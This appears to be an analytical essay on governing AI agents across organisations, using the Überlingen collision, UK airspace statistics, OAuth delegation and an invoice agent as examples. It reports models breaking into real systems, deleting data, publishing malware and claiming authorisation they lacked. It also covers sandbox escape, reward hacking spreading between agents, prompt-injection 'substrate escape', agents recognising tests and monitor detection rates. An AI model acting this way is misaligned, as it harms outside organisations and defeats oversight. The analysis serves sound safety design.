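The controller's instruction would have worked only if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advisories would have worked only if the Tupolev had climbed. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that leg, pointed out twice that the TCAS advisory was to climb. Another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Their airline's manual gave conflicting guidance. It described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. A table in the same manual listed the advisory as a recommendation. The BFU found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the causes of the accident.

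In AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), an ICAO spokesman says that the standards gave the pilot in command full authority to decide how to resolve a conflict. But each aircraft has its own pilot in command, and the two can make incompatible decisions. A Russian government spokesman says that most of the country's domestic aircraft had no TCAS, so Russian pilots were used to following controllers.

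BFU asked ICAO in October 2002 to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO's procedures now require this. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

The invoice agent could face a similar clash. Suppose the company's approver clears the payment at 10.01. At 10.02 the agent receives an instruction to wait from the bank's fraud check and sees a banner on the supplier's portal instructing customers to pay at once to avoid a late fee. Without a written order of precedence, the outcome may depend on which text the model gives more weight.

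The order can be simpler than in aviation because a payment can usually wait. The payment should need approval from both the company and the bank, and either should be able to stop it. The banner only provides information and can't authorise anything. But an agent that has already paid should update the accounts before it stops, even if told to stop, or somebody may pay again.

### The neighbour who saw it coming

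Controllers in Karlsruhe, who handled neighbouring airspace, got an automatic warning of the conflict at 21.33.24, just over two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times. Zurich's direct lines had been out of service for maintenance since 21.23, and nobody answered the final calls that got through. The letter of agreement listed a public telephone number, but the controllers had no time to try it.

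Karlsruhe's rules barred its controllers from acting outside their own area without first coordinating with the controller in charge. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision. If Zurich had answered Karlsruhe's first call, the controller there would have had a warning 73 seconds before he acted.

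A bank or supplier may likewise be the first to notice that a client company's agent is misbehaving. A bank, for example, might see forty payment orders in a minute while the company's log still looks normal. Their contract should therefore name someone at the company who will answer at any hour, and let the bank hold the payments while it calls. The bank takes a much smaller risk by pausing a payment than a stranger would by radioing instructions to an airliner.

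A party that hands over control may still be liable for what happens. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany legally responsible for the Swiss controllers' actions. Germany appealed, then settled with the Russian airline before the courts resolved the question. A company that lets a supplier's software direct its agent could face the same argument about who pays for a mistake.

### Three tiers of governance

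Reid and colleagues wrote a framework for this problem for Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026. It sorts uses of agents into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. A company's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, however capable they are.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls | Example |
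|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation | Help-desk agents inside a company |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept the same rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets | The shared framework vouches for members | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
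| Open environments | No central authority, only standards that some adopt voluntarily | Verification, or none | Each organisation for its own agents. Anything more takes collective action | A personal agent that manages accounts across the web |

An "organisation" here can be any unit with its own authority, including a department or team. The two departments whose agents paid the same invoice could count as federated if neither can overrule the other.

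The tier is easy to mistake. When a customer sends their own agent to a company's service agent, the company no longer governs every agent involved, though it may assume it does because it built the service agent for human customers. An agent can also change tier mid-task. Zenity Labs, a security firm, used prompt injection to make a personal agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software set up a new chat connection, through which it took messages from an attacker's bot. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. The invoice agent would do something similar if it followed a link from the supplier's portal to an unknown payment site.

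Reid and colleagues explain the federated tier with the example of an airline flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because ICAO provides a shared framework for operating across borders. They argue that organisations can likewise keep governing their own agents, without one controller for everything, if they also agree on common rules and infrastructure.

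The comparison is fair, and it is stronger because a real flight on that route also crosses Indonesian airspace. But it assumes several things that agents lack. The aircraft has a registered operator, each control unit expects it, and every stretch of controlled airspace has a designated authority. Governments accepted ICAO's framework by treaty, while a marketplace's terms bind only those who sign up.

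There is also little experience of agents from different companies working together. Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. Much of the framework's evidence on the federated tier therefore comes from simulations, human markets and invented cases, which are a better guide to what could go wrong than to how often it will.

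### What goes wrong at a boundary

Two organisations may use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues give the examples of fields labelled "deadline" and "authorised", which can pass every format check and still mean different things on each side. On the supplier's portal, "approved" might mean the sales team has released the invoice. If the invoice agent takes it to mean the company has accepted the goods, it could pay for a delivery the warehouse sent back.

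The framework recommends writing a shared vocabulary into the agreement. It also suggests that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before either commits, similar to a pilot's readback. This would help here only if the format required them to state whether the customer has accepted the goods, instead of repeating "approved".

Attribution, or tracing an outcome to whoever caused it, fails when each organisation's records cover only its own systems. The company's log might identify the agent by a task number, the portal's by a customer login and the bank's by a payment reference. An investigator couldn't easily tell that the three entries belong to one task. Reid and colleagues would give agents identities that every participant can check, and have each organisation sign its own part of a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature proves that the organisation committed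 itself to its account of an event, but not that the event happened.

Actions that cross a boundary are also hard to undo, because the other side has to cooperate. In the framework's example, a buyer authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and closes a deal above the new one. The company then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

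The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing. The marketplace could also have allowed a cooling-off period. Either would be much less trouble than a dispute, though a cooling-off period would also delay every legitimate deal.

### How permission travels between systems

Most large web services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited authority without sharing their password. The application requests access from the service's authorisation server, the person approves, and the server issues an access token. The token works for a limited time and only for the actions listed in its scopes.

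The bank normally won't accept a token from the company's server. Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets the agent present the company's token to the bank's server and receive one that works at the bank. The bank issues that token only if it has already decided to trust the company's tokens and worked out what each scope should allow. This arrangement is software's closest equivalent to a letter of agreement.

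The new token can name both the manager who gave the authority and the agent using it. This requires the agent to have its own credentials, as Fisher and Galluzzo recommend. Reid and colleagues would also give each running copy of an agent a separate identity, so that people reading a log can tell copies of the same software apart.

Authority should shrink every time someone passes it on. With ∩ meaning "allowed by both", the rule is:

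```
new permission = permission held
                 ∩ permission requested
                 ∩ permission the receiving system allows
```

Suppose the invoice agent hands parts of its job to two sub-agents:

| Holder | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | Read all invoices and orders, pay up to £50,000 | Leaves the post |
| Invoice agent | Read supplier invoices and orders, pay registered suppliers up to £10,000 | 10.30 |
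| Portal sub-agent | Read invoice INV-2071 on the supplier's portal | 10.10 |
| Payment sub-agent | Pay £8,400 to account GB-4471, once | 10.10 |

If an injected instruction on the portal takes over the portal sub-agent, the attacker gains the right to read one invoice. The compromised sub-agent could still ask the payment sub-agent to pay somebody else, which would make the payment sub-agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Here the payment sub-agent's limits would block the attempt, but with broader limits the system would have to check whose authority the request relied on.

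The rule also depends on both sides describing permissions in the same terms. Many OAuth scopes are broad labels such as "payments". A newer extension lets a request include an amount and a payee, but the bank has to support it. If it doesn't, a narrow permission becomes a general right to make payments when the agent exchanges its token.

When authority passes through several agents, a token can list them, but under the token exchange standard the receiving system bases its decision on the current agent and treats earlier ones as background information. The bank can therefore record the chain without judging whether each step was proper.

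### Standards work in 2026

NIST's consultation on agent identity is only preparation for standards. For open environments, Reid and colleagues point to decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which they consider mature as technical standards. These let an agent carry a signed statement that anyone can check without contacting a central register. Another scheme, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent identify itself when it requests a web page.

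There is no organisation that most people trust to issue the credentials for agents, and the identifiers that Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed would need one too. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt solved by issuing free, automatic certificates that browsers accept. The companies that supply agents can identify their own, but they have no incentive to identify agents they don't control.

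Without a trusted issuer, one person can appear to be many. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of roughly 88 agents per person. If a supplier's portal limited each agent to ten requests a minute, a person with 88 agents could still send 880.

If Microsoft, Amazon and Google implement agent identity differently, companies that bought from different vendors may be unable to share infrastructure. Reid and colleagues note that no institution has clearly taken on the work of connecting these systems.

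Payments are further ahead. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two large banks, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. A payment network can do this because it already has contracts with the banks and rules for disputes. Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems.

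### Taking permission back

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it. Many systems accept a token if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired, without contacting the server that issued it. This is quick, but a revoked token keeps working on those systems until it expires.

Suppose no token lasts more than ten minutes. The company withdraws the invoice agent's authority at 10.02, but the agent's token runs until 10.10. At 10.09 the agent exchanges it for a ten-minute bank token, and at 10.18 a sub-agent exchanges that one for another. The sub-agent can now act until 10.28, 26 minutes after the company withdrew the agent's authority, and it could continue by exchanging tokens again.

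If no token were allowed to outlast the one it came from, the whole chain would end at 10.10. Every server that issues tokens in the chain would have to apply this rule, including other companies' servers.

The bank could instead check the token with the company's server each time an agent uses it, so that withdrawal would take effect almost at once. But the bank would depend on its connection to the company, as Karlsruhe depended on the telephone. If the connection failed, the bank would have to refuse genuine payments or accept orders it couldn't verify, and for the final payment, refusing is the better choice.

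In decentralised systems, the issuer may not know who holds a copy of a credential or who will check it, so it may be unable to tell them when the credential is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly and reissue them often. Reid and colleagues warn that this doesn't suit long-running agents. An agent running continuously for five days on ten-minute credentials would need 720 of them, and a failed renewal could interrupt it halfway through a task.

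Stopping an agent doesn't always stop its sub-agents. If the invoice agent crashes or somebody shuts it down, a sub-agent may keep working unsupervised. Within one company, Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain, giving every agent a time limit, and capping how many can run at once. The time limit is the most dependable because it works even when the signal gets lost.

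A shutdown signal won't stop a sub-agent on a supplier's platform unless the supplier has agreed to honour it. In an open environment, nobody can enforce a shutdown across every system. In the framework's extreme case, an agent copies itself and obtains its own computing power, so it keeps running after the task ends. The company that started it could still be answerable for what it did.

### The invoice agent's route

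On the trip from the mailbox to the bank, authority changes hands three times.

| Step | Who has authority | What the agent presents | What that party can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emailed invoice | Company | Mailbox credential | The email and the agent's log |
| Check the purchase order | Company | Accounting credential | The order and the agent's log |
| Compare the invoice on the portal | Supplier | Portal login | A customer account opening one invoice |
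| Order the payment | Bank | Single-use payment token | The payer, account, amount and reference |
| Receive the money | Supplier's bank | Nothing | An incoming payment |

The company has contracts with its own bank and the supplier, but not with the supplier's bank. If the money goes to the wrong account there, the company has to ask its own bank to request it back.

None of the parties in the table sees the whole task. The company sees most of it, because its agent's log covers every call. But it can't see that the supplier's credit department is about to cancel the invoice, or that a clerk there has just changed the bank details on the portal. The supplier sees a login but doesn't know it is part of a payment already under way. The bank sees an ordinary payment order from a good customer.

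When controllers hand off a flight, they pass along its identity and plan. A company could similarly attach one task number to every call its agent makes, and ask the supplier and the bank involved to log it. An investigator could then match their records. The company should send the number without the rest of the file, because the bank doesn't need to know what was bought, and details that are harmless separately can reveal confidential information when combined.

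The first two steps are under singular governance. The payment is federated because the account agreement binds both the company and the bank. The portal is federated only if the supplier's terms cover agents and the supplier can rely on its customers to follow them. Otherwise, the agent enters an open environment whenever it logs in, even though the company has known the supplier for years.

### How far clearance can reach

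Clearance is most feasible under singular governance, where one company can check every tool call, change an agent's permissions mid-task and shut the agent down without anyone else's consent.

Under federated governance, clearance has to work leg by leg, as it does for an international flight. The company clears its agent to act, and each outside owner clears what happens in its own system. Their agreement should name one authority for each shared record, so that two parties can't change it at the same time. The agreement should also specify whose refusal counts and whom to call when something looks wrong.

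The invoice handover could begin at 10.02, when the agent asks the supplier to freeze INV-2071. The supplier's system freezes version 7 of the invoice for two minutes and returns the amount and account number. The company's checker compares these with the order and its own supplier register, then clears one payment for version 7. The bank accepts or refuses the payment. If the supplier has heard nothing by 10.04, the freeze lapses and the credit department can make its change.

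The company should not mark the invoice as paid until the bank confirms, and the agent should not order the payment if the freeze has lapsed. Both parties accept a small restriction for two minutes, and neither has to give the other control of its systems. The supplier has to build the freeze, though, and may not bother to for one customer.

In an open environment, the company can clear its agent to leave but has nobody to coordinate its arrival with. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted. The company can narrow the agent's job until it can do little harm, or let it deal only through infrastructure the company trusts, with a limit on how much is at stake with any one counterparty. These measures control what the agent may spend or send but not what the other side does next, so they resemble permission to enter class G airspace more than a clearance through it.

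Moving more tasks into the federated tier would extend clearance further than improving the company's own checker. That requires a trusted issuer of agent identities, a way to notify everyone who might accept a permission that it has been withdrawn, and agreement on who is liable for mistakes. Governments solved a similar problem in the airspace over the high seas by deciding which country would control each part. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise an identity issuer, but none has taken on the work.

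Payment networks could be the first to exercise authority across systems, since they can already recognise an agent and refuse a transaction. They could cover the invoice agent's final step, the payment, fairly soon. The supplier's portal is harder to cover, because thousands of suppliers run their own portals and no intermediary network connects them to their customers.

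## Do agents keep to clearances and act on warnings?

Even if the company, the supplier and the bank agree on who can freeze an invoice and who can stop a payment, the invoice agent might not comply. Advice doesn't protect anyone if the recipient misreads or ignores it. Requiring clearance has the same weakness if an agent can act without it.

Pilots can generally be expected to comply because they have passed exams, fly registered aircraft and could be hurt in a collision. Courts can also punish them afterwards. The CAA lists the successful prosecution of a pilot who twice flew a jet through class D airspace near Stansted without clearance, disrupting four aircraft that were coming in to land. An AI agent can't be injured or lose a licence. A court can fine the company that runs it, but the fine changes the agent's behaviour only if someone then retrains or restricts it.

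### Pilots who enter without clearance

The CAA's *Airspace Infringements* (2026) records 1,136 reports of British pilots entering airspace without authorisation in 2025, or about three a day. About four in five of these reported infringements were in controlled airspace, and the rest were in other areas with entry rules, such as danger areas and zones where transponders are compulsory. Around 10% of the reports proved wrong, because faulty equipment had given the wrong height for the aircraft.

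Most of the causes the CAA lists are mistakes, not defiance. Pilots planned badly, set their altimeters wrongly or got distracted. Some expected a clearance and acted as though they had received it. Others were on a Basic Service and thought a controller was watching them on radar and would keep them out, which that service does not promise.

Warnings often failed too. Many pilots use a moving-map app that sounds an alert near controlled airspace. Some dismissed the first alert because they already knew about the airspace above them, then climbed slowly into it without getting another. Others had cancelled so many alerts that they dismissed new ones before taking them in.

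In 96 cases the pilot had already infringed within the previous two years, and 40 of those pilots had been through formal retraining in between. These figures can't show how well the retraining works, because they leave out the retrained pilots who did not infringe again. Experience does not prevent every infringement either, since in 113 cases the pilot in command was an instructor giving a lesson.

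Reported infringements fell by about 20% between 2022 and 2025 but may now be rising. The Airspace & Safety Initiative's *Statistics* page gives 1,111 for the first nine months of 2026, up 17% from 947 in the same months of 2025. Better weather or more thorough reporting could explain some of the increase.

### Near misses and the missing flying hours

The UK Airprox Board assesses reports of aircraft that came too close to each other. Its *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* covers 298 near misses in 2024, 208 of them between crewed aircraft. Of those 208, 92% happened in class G airspace, and 75 carried a risk of collision.

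The count can make uncontrolled airspace look more dangerous than it is because it leaves out how much flying takes place there. If, for illustration, 95% of the relevant flying hours were in class G, its rate of near misses per hour would be about 40% lower than the rate elsewhere. If the share were 50%, its rate would be more than eleven times as high. Infringement counts have the opposite bias, because pilots don't need a clearance to enter class G and so can't infringe it.

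Counts by type of service have a similar problem. Pilots who ask for radar help may be more careful, or may be flying somewhere busier, so a raw comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the service. But the UK Airprox Board (2026) does recommend a radar-based service wherever possible. In a recent case, it listed the controller's lack of a duty to monitor a flight on a Basic Service as a contributory factor (UK Airprox Board, 2026).

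A pilot's last defence against a mid-air collision is to look out for other aircraft and avoid them, and the Board ranks this "see and avoid" barrier among the five weakest in its 2024 cases. In 15 of the 16 drone near misses it could fully evaluate, the pilot of the crewed aircraft never knew the drone was there. Something had already gone wrong in all these cases, so they can't show how often pilots see each other in time and nobody files a report.

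Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that people will follow them. The share of near misses that happened around airfields, which have published procedures for arriving and leaving, rose from 17% in 2023 to 24% in 2024. The Board found evidence that pilots weren't following those procedures.

### Claude models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had crossed a boundary. Each model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional target's computer as part of a cyber-security exercise. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. They ran without the usual safeguards, and in seven runs they broke into real organisations' systems.

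Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as severe apart from the fourth incident. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because most of the transcripts probably never gave a model such a boundary to cross.

Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness. For anyone designing permissions, it is more useful to ask how each model treated the boundary.

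After its target machine shut down, an internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The mistake was not entirely innocent. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, whereas the original had read only 31% of it that way.

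Claude Opus 4.7 judged that the boundary did not apply. It noted that it had reached a real company, but the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's, and the model treated the company as part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that nobody had.

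Claude Mythos 5 came closest to disregarding the boundary. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing the internet around it as simulated. When Anthropic replayed a key moment with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays both with and without the stronger signs. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, so nobody can say for certain whether Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation or disregarded the boundary.

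### Which warnings worked

Anthropic also replayed the incidents with different warnings. Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference, since the model had already identified it as real. A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

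The timing of a reminder mattered as much as its wording. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The pilots who dismissed an alert and then climbed slowly into controlled airspace had a similar problem.

Giving the model a way to abandon its task also helped. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task, and in every replay the model used it within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command didn't work. The model broke into an outsider's machine during the same run. Agents need an option like a pilot's right to refuse a clearance.

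### Other incidents and newer models

A faulty set-up can't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had connected it on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*

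Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into the outsider's machine in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find out until August. By contrast, the CAA received more than 1,000 accounts of the infringements from the pilots themselves in 2025, which is how it knows about the dismissed alerts.

Newer models do better. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that was impossible to complete within the rules. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the program running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

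Anthropic also simulated ordinary software work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Training probably accounts for some of the improvement. Mythos 5's final training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic omitted them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

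### Cheating that spreads

Those tests mostly involve one agent at a time, but agents in a shared system also see when others break rules without consequences. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

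When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, which software had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked accepted and the warning was identical. Warnings also worked better in the team chat, where they cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, than in the record, where a note above the honest agent's own code made almost no difference.

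Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. Compliance varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

In the invoice system, the "paid" mark acts as an "accepted" label. If one agent skips the check on the supplier's portal and the accounting system still marks its invoice as paid, other agents that read the record may treat the shortcut as normal. An auditor should correct the record where other agents can see it, since in Vaid's tests a single line reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Keeping the bad example out of the shared record might reduce copying further, but Vaid did not test that.

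### Warnings that nobody owns

A team can also fail without anyone cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

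The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent is therefore a poor guide to what a team will do, and so is a good result on a different task.

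Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and some treated the problem as someone else's job. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

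Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the transcripts for signs that agents had shirked responsibility.

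An advisory service should therefore address each warning to a specific recipient. Suppose the accounting system warns nine agents that a fraudster is forging a supplier's invoices. Each may carry on with its own work and assume that another will stop the payments. Air traffic controllers avoid this problem by addressing an aircraft by its callsign. The company could send the warning to a named agent that has the power to suspend payments, with a person as backup. The recipient needs the authority to act as well as the information, since controllers in Karlsruhe saw the Überlingen collision coming but had no authority to direct the aircraft.

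### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Pilot | Agent | Better warnings | Training | Enforced clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the boundary | Climbs too high with the wrong altimeter setting | Research model takes the real internet for a copy | Help if they are unambiguous | Can teach the agent to stop when unsure | Works if the approver knows where the boundary is |
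| Judging that it does not apply | Expects a clearance and acts as if it had arrived | Opus 4.7 assumes a real company is part of the exercise | Help most, if they state who has given permission for what | Can teach the agent to ask who gave permission | Works, because the agent's opinion doesn't count |
| Disregarding it | Enters knowingly | Mythos 5 continues after strong signs of real harm | Help briefly, if at all | Reduces it, but nobody has eliminated it | The main protection |

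Enforcement is the only remedy that covers all three failures, since a program that checks each call doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But it works only if the approver can recognise which actions to refuse. Anthropic estimates that the classifier in Claude Code would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. A separate monitor, used after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about half when the reasoning was removed. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier.

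### How much compliance is enough

No single rate would do for every advisory tier, because an ignored warning can cost anything from a minute of a clerk's time to a lost payment. A rough test is to compare that loss with the cost of requiring clearance. Let c be the share of actions that deserve a warning, r the share of those warnings the agent acts on correctly, L the loss when it doesn't, and d the cost of clearing one action in advance. If the approver catches every problem, then:

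```
cost of advice per action    = c × (1 - r) × L
cost of clearance per action = d

advice is cheaper when  r > 1 - d / (c × L)
```

Suppose one action in 100 deserves a warning, and clearance takes 30 seconds of a clerk's time, worth 25p.

| Loss from one ignored warning | Compliance needed |
|---|---|
| £5, to restore an invoice record | Any rate will do |
| £100, to sort out a mistaken order | Over 75% |
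| £8,400, for a duplicate payment that nobody recovers | Over 99.7% |

The last figure, the share of warnings an agent must heed, is lower when the approver makes mistakes. If clearance misses 17% of problems, as Claude Code's classifier did with overreaching actions, the figure falls to about 83%. But a simple rule against paying the same invoice twice misses very little and costs almost nothing to run, which pushes it back towards 100%. An agent that ignored 3% of warnings about duplicate payments would be ignoring about ten times the acceptable number.

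An agent's compliance rate also has to hold in bad conditions, because an agent that heeds a fresh warning may ignore it three turns later, or after seeing another agent profit from ignoring one. Suppose a supplier gets paid twice only when two agents both ignore the same warning. If each agent independently ignores 10% of warnings, both will ignore the same one 1% of the time, but copies of the same model may fail together, which could raise that figure to as much as 10%.

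### Testing an agent that suspects a test

A company would need to see an agent act on about 1,000 warnings in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it ignores fewer than 0.3% of warnings. Generating that many in a simulation is easy, but the agent may behave differently outside it.

A rate measured in the laboratory could be too high or too low. Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, but in its simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake. Asking the agent whether it suspects a test won't settle which way the rate is wrong, because it may not state every suspicion.

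Compliance is better measured during real work, with a hidden block behind the warning. The accounting system could warn the invoice agent that another agent is already handling an invoice, record whether the invoice agent tries to pay it anyway, and block the payment if so. The warning shouldn't mention the block, because the test would then measure how agents behave when they know they can't succeed. Most of these warnings should be ones the system would have sent anyway, so that the agent has no artificial scenario to detect.

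The company would randomly vary how many turns pass between the warning and the chance to act, whether the shared record contains another agent's violation, and whether the agent can finish its task without breaking the rule. It would repeat the test whenever it changed the model. It should also log every warning, including those the agents obeyed, so that it has the denominator that Britain's near-miss figures lack. If compliance stayed above the required rate in the worst of these conditions, the company could remove the block for that kind of action and rely on advice.
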